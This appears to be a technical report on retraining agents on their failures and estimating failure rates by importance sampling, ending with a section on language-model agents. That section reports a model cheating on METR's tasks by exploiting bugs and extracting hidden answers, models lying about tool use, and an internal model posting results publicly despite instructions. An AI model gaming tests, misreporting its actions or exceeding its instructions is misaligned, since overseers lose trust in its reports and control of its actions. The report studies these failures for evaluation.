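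These robots started with no training, so they needed easy terrain to learn to walk at all. An agent that already passes most ordinary scenarios should have less need for easy ones. The step-up rule is still useful for a hard failure, because a tester can start from an easier variant and move towards the original. For the warehouse cart, the tester could start the cart 8 m from the box and move the start closer each time half the runs pass.

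Selection matters most when useful scenarios are rare. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), PLR and ACCEL did far better than random sampling when only 2.7% of the generated problems were solvable. When the researchers raised this share to 83.4%, random sampling caught up. A tester who has discarded impossible scenarios may therefore gain less from a complicated score.

Sometimes the scenarios are suitable but the agent has become worse at learning. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied PLR on physics puzzles of three sizes. On the largest, PLR kept giving high priority to scenarios with low learnability, while the agent's network weights grew and its value estimates became worse at ranking outcomes. The researchers limited the size of the weights and had the network predict a distribution over value ranges instead of one number. Success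 rates rose without changing the selection rule, and most of the gain on the largest puzzles came from limiting the weights.

### Rebuilding failures from deployment

For scenarios that the agent almost never passes, reinforcement learning may need help from examples of success. *F4R* provides them automatically. It starts with a robot policy that learned from human demonstrations, then works in rounds:

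1. A vision-language model reviews video of a failed run and identifies the earliest mistake and the conditions that seem to have caused it.
2. The system rebuilds the objects and workspace in a simulator.
3. It varies the settings linked to the failure, such as the angle of a drawer, and keeps the others fixed.
4. It adapts earlier successful movements to the new scenes and keeps those that work as simulated demonstrations.
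5. The policy trains on the simulated and original demonstrations together, then practises in the rebuilt scenes by reinforcement learning.
6. The robot returns to work, and its remaining failures start the next round.

The researchers tested it on four real tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. Each figure in the table comes from 80 trials, 20 per task. The last three rows show results with one part of the method left out.

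| Training | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new human demonstrations of the failed cases | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad random variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Full method | 93.75% | 90% |
| No simulated demonstrations | 76.25% | 32.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 90% | 83.75% |
| No original demonstrations | 85% | 86.25% |

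Without the simulated demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate in the failure conditions by only about six points, because the starting policy succeeded there too rarely to have much to learn from. With demonstrations alone, the success rate reached 83.75%, so they account for most of the improvement.

The comparison with human demonstrations gave each method an hour to prepare data. The full method used ten minutes of simulated experience, with the rest of the hour set aside for reconstruction. It beat human demonstrations by only two trials in 80 in the original conditions. In the failure conditions it won by 15 trials, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

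The diagnosis in step 1 can be wrong, which could make the system vary the wrong settings. In a separate test on 80 runs, the model correctly identified both the stage and the cause of the failure on its first attempt in 69 runs. Lighting changes and subtle camera shifts were the hardest to identify.

### Perturbing failure states

*RoboCoEvo* also creates demonstrations from failures, but it works entirely in simulation and groups the failures first. A language model sorts a sample of failed runs into recurring kinds, such as a two-armed robot getting stuck with an object in each hand. For each kind, it writes one program to detect the failure and another to recover from it. The system accepts a recovery program only if it works on at least 70% of the failure states held back for testing. It then runs the program from the recorded states and from perturbed copies of them, and saves the successful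 recoveries as demonstrations.

Some corrective demonstrations start after the mistake and show how to recover, while others start earlier and show how to avoid it. The researchers retrain the policy by sampling original and corrective demonstrations in equal proportion. They repeated the whole process twice on three sets of household and tabletop tasks.

| Task set | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
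|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| RoboTwin | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 79% | 88% | 91% |

The researchers also compared kinds of training data on one task, picking up trash. All the versions with added data used about the same amount of it, and they tested each version on 40 episodes. The partial score is the share of the task's goals that the robot met.

| Added data | Partial score | Success |
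|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 42.5% |
| More successful demonstrations, unrelated to failures | 0.64 | 35% |
| A separate correction for each failure | 0.27 | 20% |
| The same, with perturbed copies | 0.48 | 37.5% |
| One recovery program for each kind of failure | 0.76 | 50% |
| The same, with perturbed copies | 0.84 | 58% |

The robot did worse after training on a separate correction for each failure than it did with no extra training. The researchers think the corrections were too inconsistent, because a robot with a movable base, trunk and arm can reach the same object in many ways. If so, a tester should group similar failures and teach one solution for each group. However, the test had only forty episodes, and the eight-point gain in success from adding perturbed copies to the shared programs amounts to three of them. The time saved is clearer, since gathering enough failures and recording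 the demonstrations took 36 hours of GPU time with perturbed copies and 147 hours without them.

### Learning from retries

In Hao and colleagues' method, the robot generates its own corrections. After a failed attempt, the system finds the short sequences of actions during which the value estimate fell most and treats them as probable mistakes. For the same situations, it samples other actions from the policy, discards any that are too similar or too different, and picks the ones with the highest estimated value. It then adjusts the policy to prefer these to the mistakes. This takes ten training steps and a few seconds. The robot then tries again with small random changes to its movements.

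The paper reports an average gain of 17.6 percentage points in simulation, but that figure compares up to five attempts with a single attempt. A fairer comparison would be with a robot that also gets five attempts but learns nothing between them.

| Simulated tasks | One attempt | Up to five, no learning | Up to five, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
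| RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Learning therefore adds about four to six points. These results measure recovery during use, but successful retries can also serve as training data. When the researchers trained the policy on them, it kept improving and needed fewer scene resets than with the other methods. Each retry begins in the scene the failed attempt left, so it mainly teaches the robot to recover. To also teach the robot to avoid the mistake, a tester would need demonstrations that start before it happens.

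### Hard cases in driving logs

A company that runs a fleet of cars may have millions of recorded traffic scenes, most of them uneventful. It can run the current policy on them in simulation and train more often on the scenes the policy fails or nearly fails. Suppose a million scenes include 1,000 failures. A random batch of 256 scenes would contain a failure only about one time in four. Raising the share of failures to 10% would put about 26 in each batch, but every failed scene would then appear 111 times as often as an ordinary one, and the policy could memorize those 1,000 scenes.

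Generating new scenes for retraining, as Do and colleagues do, reduces the repetition. Editing recorded traffic, as Liu and colleagues do to create tests, is another way to reduce it. Recorded road users also don't react when the tested car behaves differently from the original driver. If the tested car brakes earlier, a following car that repeats its recorded path may run into it. The tester has to make the other road users react, or at least discard collisions that any real driver would have avoided.

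### Forgetting

Training an agent on its failures changes the same network that handles ordinary scenarios, so it can damage the agent's other skills. In *F4R*, leaving out the original demonstrations reduced success in the original conditions from 75 of 80 trials (93.75%) to 68 (85%). In the failure conditions, it reduced the number of successes by only three. The larger drop could be partly chance, but it is consistent with forgetting.

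The remedy is to keep ordinary material in the training throughout. During reinforcement learning, *F4R* minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\text{failure scenarios}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{original demonstrations})$$

where β sets how strongly the policy has to keep reproducing the original demonstrations. *RoboCoEvo* uses its equal mix for the same purpose and also keeps the corrections from earlier rounds, so that a later round doesn't undo them. The researchers did not test other proportions, so there is no evidence that 1:1 is the best. An agent without demonstrations can use ordinary scenarios instead, like the random half of each batch in Rutherford and colleagues' method.

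### Overfitting to the rebuilt scene

An agent can also learn the details of a rebuilt scene instead of the skill it lacks. If the box is always 4 m from the cart, the cart might learn to brake after a fixed time and hit a box at 3 m. The Go program KataGo had a similar problem. It trained on positions from one attack but still lost to new variations of it.

Varying the scenario helps, but it matters which settings are varied. In *RoboCoEvo*, the perturbed copies gave results at least as good as a larger number of original failure states. In *F4R*, varying only the settings linked to each failure gave 90% success in the failure conditions, compared with 77.5% for broad variation. The robot also learned to cope with other changes, and its average success on a fruit-picking task with altered layouts, lighting, backgrounds and distracting objects rose from 46.25% to 90%.

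Some test scenarios should be of kinds the agent did not train on. On random terrain, the Go1 robot scored about the same after training on easy terrain (61.6%) as after training with the step-up rule (62.3%). On new types of terrain, the robot trained with the step-up rule scored seven points higher.

### Excess caution

If the training scenarios contain far more hazards than real use does, an agent may learn to be careful everywhere. Suppose a car is passing a parked van, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. If a pedestrian steps out and the car does not brake, the penalty is 20. Braking always prevents the accident but carries a penalty of 1, whether or not anyone steps out. If the chance that a pedestrian steps out is h, the expected penalty for continuing is 20h, so braking is better only if h is above 5%.

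| Scenarios | Chance of a hazard | Cost of continuing | Cost of braking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1% | 0.2 | 1 | Continue |
| Equal mix of deployment and hard scenarios | 25.5% | 5.1 | 1 | Brake |
| Hard scenarios only | 50% | 10 | 1 | Brake |

If the car can't tell the dangerous vans from the harmless ones, training on hard scenarios teaches it to brake at every van. In deployment, the penalty is then 1 per van, instead of 0.2 for continuing. Mixing hard and ordinary scenarios equally may protect against forgetting, but it doesn't prevent this. Continuing remains the better choice only if hard scenarios make up less than about 8% of the training.

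The best remedy is to give the agent information that helps it tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Suppose a camera can detect feet under the van in 90% of the dangerous cases, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. In deployment, the chance of a hazard is about 15% after an alarm and 0.1% without one. The best policy is to brake only after an alarm, with an average penalty of about 0.08 per van. But if half the training scenarios are dangerous, the chance of a hazard without an alarm is still 9.5%, so the car learns to brake even when there is no alarm. Braking only after an alarm is the best policy in training only if less than a third of the scenarios are dangerous. The tester can lower the proportion by adding harmless scenarios that look like the dangerous ones.

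Importance weights are another remedy. The tester multiplies the effect of each training scenario by the frequency of its type in deployment divided by the frequency of that type in training. With 50% hazards in training and 1% in deployment, a dangerous scenario gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a harmless one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted penalty for continuing is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.2, as in deployment. But each dangerous scenario has only a fiftieth of its unweighted effect on the policy, so the agent loses part of the benefit of practising on it.

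The agent also needs examples of what to do instead of the mistake. When Hao and colleagues tried a version of their method that only pushed the policy away from failed actions, average success over six test settings fell from 74.9% to 61.3%, below the 68.3% for retrying without learning. On the door-opening task, success fell from 86.7% to 44.0%. These results are related to excess caution but don't test it directly. The robot studies mainly report task success, which would reveal a robot that refuses to move but not one that hesitates at every step and still finishes.

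### When to stop

The tester can save a version of the agent at regular intervals and stop training when success on failure scenarios kept out of training no longer rises, or when ordinary performance starts to fall. The last version isn't always the best, as Uesato and colleagues found with their humanoid agents. Gains usually shrink from round to round. Three rounds of *F4R* raised success on stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, then to 90%, and then to 95%, while success on fruit picking reached 100% in the first round.

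The tester has to look for failures again before starting another round. After one round of *RoboCoEvo* on BEHAVIOR-1K, the old detectors correctly identified only 54% of the new policy's failed runs, compared with 97% for the policy they were written for. Revising the detectors raised this to 96%.

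## Measuring failure rates before and after retraining

After retraining, the tester wants to know how often the new agent will fail in use, and whether that is less often than before. Hard scenarios can't answer this directly. Suppose that 99% of the scenarios in deployment are common ones, in which the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, and 1% are rare ones, in which it fails once in 100. Its true failure rate is

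$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011$$

or about one failure in 9,100 episodes. A test set split evenly between the two kinds would show a rate of about 0.005, or one in 200, which is some 45 times too high.

The same test set can also be misleading about whether retraining helped. Suppose the new agent fails half as often in rare scenarios but ten times as often in common ones. The failure rate falls from 0.0050 to 0.0026 on the evenly split set but rises from 0.00011 to 0.00015 in deployment.

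### Correcting for the choice of scenarios

Let P(x) be the frequency of scenario x in deployment, q(x) its frequency in the test, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails in it. The deployment failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The second sum is an average over the test set in which each failure counts P(x)/q(x) times. This factor is the importance weight, and the estimate from n test episodes is

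$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it passed. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test gives every scenario that can occur and fail some chance of selection.

In the evenly split test, a common scenario has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a rare one 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted rate is 0.5 × 1.98 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, which is again 0.00011.

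The estimate from a single test can still be inaccurate. In 10,000 episodes split evenly between rare and common scenarios, the tester can expect about 50 failures in the rare ones, which contribute 50 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0001 to the estimate. About 95% of the time, no failure occurs in a common scenario, and the estimate is close to 0.0001. Otherwise there is usually one, which adds 1.98/10,000 and triples the estimate.

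The weights are also only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of deployment. If rare scenarios make up 2% of real use instead of 1%, the true failure rate is 0.00021, and running more tests will not reveal the error.

### Which scenarios to run

Testing scenarios in proportion to how much they contribute to the failure rate gives too few tests to common scenarios. In the example, rare scenarios cause 91% of failures, so they would get 91% of the tests. Each failure in a common scenario would then have a weight of 11, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether one happened to occur. The table shows how many tests each allocation needs to match the precision of 100 random tests.

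| Share of tests on rare scenarios | How chosen | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | As in deployment | 100 |
| 24% | Square root of risk | 16 |
| 50% | Even split | 20 |
| 91% | In proportion to risk | 100 |

Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root is the best choice when the outcome of a scenario depends partly on chance. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when

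$$q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The tester doesn't know f, so the failure predictor supplies an estimate of it. The procedure is then as follows.

1. Draw a scenario at random from the deployment distribution.
2. Accept it for testing with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent on T accepted scenarios.
4. Calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

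where Z is the average of √f over a large number of random scenarios. Finding Z requires no episodes, only predictions. If Z is 0.02, a failure with a predicted risk of 0.04 counts 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 times, and a failure with a predicted risk of 0.0001 counts twice. If every prediction is too high by the same factor, Z rises by the square root of that factor and the error cancels.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes this method needs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. In the driving task it needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. In the humanoid task it needed 15,000, while random testing needed 510,000, well above the number of episodes used to train the agent. To check the estimates, the researchers first established the true rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

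A failure rate estimate that is accurate to within a factor of three can distinguish a reliable agent from a poor one, but it is too coarse for most comparisons before and after retraining. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, the estimate could be anywhere from one in 330,000 to one in 37,000. Two tests of the same agent could therefore differ almost ninefold, so a tester needs many more episodes to confirm that retraining halved the failure rate.

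The method is more immediately useful for choosing which saved version of an agent to deploy. Of the 50 humanoid versions, 36 had not failed in random testing, which left no basis for choosing among them. The new estimator soon produced failures in the weaker versions, and the version chosen with it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Random testing had still not identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes. However, the lowest of 50 estimates is probably too low, because a version can rank first partly by luck. The tester should measure the chosen version again on new scenarios before reporting its failure rate.

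### When the sampler neglects a real danger

Suppose the predictor wrongly assigns the rare scenarios a failure probability near zero. They make up 1% of deployment, but the sampler selects them for only one test in 100,000. In 10,000 episodes, there is about a 10% chance of testing even one rare scenario and about a 0.1% chance of recording a failure in one. About nine times in ten, the agent will pass every episode and the tester will report a failure rate of zero. With more episodes, the estimate will settle near 0.00001, which is the contribution of the common scenarios alone and less than a tenth of the true rate. If the agent does fail a rare scenario during the 10,000 episodes, that failure has a weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. The method is still correct on average, but only because very rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

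A tester usually can't tell from the result that the sampler missed important failures, because the margin of error is calculated from the same episodes. Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler covered all the important failures, because the estimates would otherwise have varied far more. But they could compare those estimates with a failure rate measured over millions of random episodes, which a tester usually doesn't have.

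One safeguard is to reserve part of the test for ordinary sampling. In He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, the sampler for recorded scenes is a mixture,

$$q(x) = \varepsilon\,P(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,r(x)$$

where r(x) favours scenarios with a high predicted risk and ε is the share of ordinary draws. No weight can then exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the neglected scenarios get at least 10 of the 10,000 tests and a maximum weight of 10. This prevents the enormous overestimate, but with only 10 tests the tester still has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure there.

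Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's estimate. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes. The added random testing mainly protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, because it will find nothing if they are rare.

If an agent can fail in several unrelated ways, the sampler has to cover all of them. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a sampler for vehicle tests that combines several distributions, each centred on the most likely scenario in one dangerous region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that adjusts such a mixture during sampling, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100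 to one in 100,000. Samplers that adjust themselves usually need a score of how close each run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues avoided these samplers because a result of only pass or fail gives the samplers too little information.

Uneven weights also reduce how much a test is worth. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

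Eleven episodes, ten with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 10, have an effective sample size of 20²/110, or about 3.6. He and colleagues tested a real robot arm in 50 weighted trials of putting a banana on a plate, with an effective sample size of 12.4. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) before retraining to 3.7% (1.3–6.6%) afterwards. However, an effective sample size close to n doesn't prove good coverage, because if the sampler never tests the neglected scenarios, their large weights don't enter the formula.

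### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of importance weights in testing, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the vehicles around a self-driving car to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in front of it, at selected moments and to drive normally otherwise. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so they trained these vehicles only on the critical ones. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data.

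Because the adversary acts repeatedly during an episode, the weight is a product over all time steps:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

where u_t is the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvre at step t and s_t is the traffic situation. Suppose a driver cuts in with probability 0.001 in ordinary traffic and 0.1 in the test. A crash that follows one such move has a weight of 0.01, and a crash that needs two has a weight of 0.0001.

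In a simulation of a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial tests, about 20,000 times the rate of 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates of different types of crash in the adversarial tests matched those in ordinary traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 adversarial tests, compared with 190 million ordinary ones.

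An alternative version of the adversary learned only from episodes generated by its current behaviour. It caused more and more crashes during training, but the weighted crash rate was too low. A sampler that produces many failures may just be repeating the kinds it has already learned to cause.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Tests in ordinary traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million, respectively. These rates apply to their model of ordinary traffic, which they built from recorded driving. The tests varied the other vehicles and the roads but not, for example, the weather.

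*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the scarcity of dangerous events as a general obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. The group then moved from testing to training. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%, though it elsewhere says "up to 90%" and gives no crash rates. Near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and they show how a car can avoid a crash. Henry Liu, who led the work, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training against one problem is followed by the appearance of another side of it or of entirely new problems.

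*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related sampler to a commercial autonomous truck system, and found rare failures where random testing found none. Estimating how often such failures occur is harder than finding them because it also requires good coverage.

### Testing the retrained agent

A single failure rate doesn't show whether retraining taught the agent a general skill or only how to handle a few scenes, or whether it made the agent worse at something else. The tester should therefore do new runs of both the original and retrained agents on several sets of scenarios. For the warehouse cart, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

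| Scenarios | Old agent fails | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures used in retraining | 82 | 5 |
| 100 failures of kinds kept out of retraining | 80 | 63 |
| 2,000 old passes, mostly near misses | 20 | 52 |
| 500 scenarios from a new search against each agent | 60 | 48 |
| 10,000 ordinary scenarios | 9 | 12 |

The retrained cart learned little beyond the scenarios it practised. It fails more often in situations that the old agent handled, and its ordinary performance hasn't measurably changed. A tester who looked only at the first row would report that retraining had removed 94% of failures.

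Running the old agent again matters because the tester selected those scenarios for its failures. Suppose the old agent fails half the time in each of 100 scenarios, and each is in the set because the agent failed there once. On a rerun, it will pass about 50 of them without any retraining. If the tester compares the new agent only with the 100 original failures, a new agent that is no better than the old one will still seem to have improved in about 50 scenarios.

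The second row is useful only if the tester splits the failures by type. A random split would put some wet-floor crashes in training and nearly identical ones in the test. Keeping every wet-floor crash out of training shows whether the cart has learned to allow for stopping distance in general. He and colleagues demonstrated the difference on an artificial classification problem with ten small regions that break the main rule. A network trained on one of these regions was right about 45% of the time on the other nine, slightly worse than guessing. The paper's averages imply that it was right about 99% of the time on the region it was trained on. A test using a random split of examples from that region would have shown only the 99% figure.

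A second network was trained on all ten exceptions but only one region that follows the main rule, while the first was trained on ten such regions. The second network reached 77% accuracy on the nine exceptions but only 71% on ordinary cases, compared with 92% for the first. Because training on exceptions can come with lower accuracy on ordinary cases, the tester reruns scenarios the agent passed before. Near misses are good candidates for rerunning, since a small change in the policy can turn them into failures.

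Retesting scenarios that the original agent passed can also reveal new failures hidden by a lower overall rate. He and colleagues retrained a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning to walk over bumps and hollows. Their final system keeps the original policy and switches to the retrained one when the predicted risk is high. Its weighted failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000, down from 3.58. But among nearly 120,000 pairs of episodes with matching random seeds, the new system passed 681 that the original had failed and failed 335 that the original had passed, or about one new failure for every two removed. These counts aren't deployment frequencies, because the tests favoured difficult terrain. Retraining also accounts for only part of the lower rate. The rate was 2.43 in 10,000 after the last round of training, and changing the risk level at which the system switches policies reduced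 it to 1.47.

In two simulated tests of robots that follow written instructions, replacing the original policies with the retrained ones raised the failure rate from 1.87% to 2.13% in one test and from 14.4% to 16.3% in the other. Switching between the old and new policies lowered the rates to 1.40% and 13.3%. In the second test, the combined system repaired 19 failures and introduced eight among 1,000 episodes. If retraining had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to eight would still occur about 5% of the time.

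The new search has to target the new agent, because a sampler based on the old agent's failures will mostly test situations that retraining has fixed and may neglect those where the new agent now fails. The estimated failure rate will then usually be too low, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. He and colleagues used the same risk model to choose training scenarios, switch between policies and select test scenarios. Although they updated the model with new episodes and kept some uniform sampling in the tests, a danger the model missed could be absent from training, trigger no switch and hardly appear in the evaluation. The tester can reduce this risk by training a separate predictor for the retest or using a method that needs no predictor. Both agents should get the same search budget, because a longer search will usually find more failures.

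Testing on ordinary scenarios is the check that depends least on anyone's judgement of what is dangerous. If the agent rarely fails, this testing can't measure its failure rate precisely, but it can reveal a large regression. It also shows whether the agent has become slower or more hesitant.

### What a clean test rules out

If the retrained agent passes every one of n independent tests, the formula for random testing gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

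$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 tests this is 5.8%.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

One failure in 50 raises the limit to 9.1%. With so few tests, even an improvement that looks clear can be weak evidence. If the old agent failed 5 of 50 tests and the new one failed none, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.06).

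The limit assumes that the tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution. Fifty variants of one recorded crash don't meet this condition, and passing them all is little evidence about anything except that crash. The limit also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance and used the set once. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing 50 tests by luck. If the tester retrains it ten times without improving it, and runs 50 new tests after each round, the chance that at least one round has no failures is 55%. Reusing the same 50 scenarios is worse, because each round of retraining can fit the agent more closely to them.

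A test on selected scenarios that finds no failures needs a different calculation. With the mixture that He and colleagues use, the deployment failure rate can be at most 1/ε times the rate in the test, where ε is the share of ordinary draws. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 1.0% on the deployment rate, the same as 300 random tests without a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of weighted samples, which lets a tester attach a confidence level to the result.

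## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a task in words and carries it out by writing text and calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A tester can record its work, rebuild the situations it handled badly and retrain it, much as with a robot. But its scenarios consist of an instruction, the files and accounts the agent can reach, and any earlier conversation. These have no natural scale like a cart's speed, which a tester can vary from 4 to 6 m/s. There is no obvious distance between two emails, for example, so methods that spread tests evenly over a range don't apply directly.

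Situations are also harder to restore. The tester can copy a saved conversation exactly, but a website may have changed since, or a colleague may have edited the file the agent was working on.

Action uncertainty needs a new measure too, because the network assigns probabilities to tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than actions. For example, an agent that has to free disk space might be certain to delete the log folder but have four equally likely ways to write the command. The normalised entropy over the four wordings is then 1, although the agent has no doubt about what to do. Entropy can also be low when the action is uncertain, if the agent writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning might lead to deleting the folder in half of the runs and to asking the user in the other half. After the agent has reached either conclusion, the tokens that express the action have probabilities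 close to 1, so the entropy there is close to 0.

The first problem, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is that the probability of one sentence leaves out every other sentence with the same meaning. A tester can instead sample the whole response perhaps 20 times, group the results by what the agent did, and calculate the entropy over the groups. This takes 20 runs instead of one, and the entropy is still low when the agent consistently makes the same mistake.

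### What counts as a failure

Failure is often a matter of judgement for a language-model agent, whereas a fall or a collision is easy to define. The choice of rule for judging failure can change the result more than retraining would. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

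METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
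|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs can support such different answers because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose an agent tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two of five) if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task falls within the agent's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success.

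Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The usual rule suits a tester who wants to know what the agent achieves by permitted means, but one who worries about what it could do without restraint may learn more from the cheating runs. The tester should therefore record "passed by forbidden means" as a separate outcome. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the wording must stay the same in tests before and after retraining.

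### Tests from recorded conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use recorded conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information.

1. Pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep the conversation up to that point.
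2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a grader, a language model that follows fixed written instructions.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real replies and compare the rates.

The conversations occur in the same proportions as in real use, so the rates need no importance weights. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers made these forecasts from conversations with GPT-5.2 and fixed them after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real rates.

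| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very good, but the last was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

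Over three releases, the method correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, got 7 of the 13 right. But for GPT-5.4, the new method was no better on average than forecasting that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66), and it was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but a tester can't know beforehand which ones those will be.

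To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recorded conversations. Any difference from its real rates then had to come from the test environment, the software that ran the scenarios. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so conversations with an older model were good enough to use as scenarios.

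Like random testing, the method will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations if the sample contains only a million. Outside testers usually have no private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

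### Rebuilding tools and incidents

An agent that edits files or sends requests needs responses to its actions during a test, but connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

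A third model then had to pick the real continuation of each session from a pair containing one real and one simulated version. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them; guessing would give 50%. This test measures only whether responses are plausible, so a simulator could score well even if its simulated database returned believable records that the real one does not contain.

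Single incidents can also become tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one task, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public code repository, and the model did so. A tester could vary this conflict between a user's instruction and one in a file by changing the two destinations, the order of the instructions or the amount of work in between. The amount of work may matter most, since OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs.

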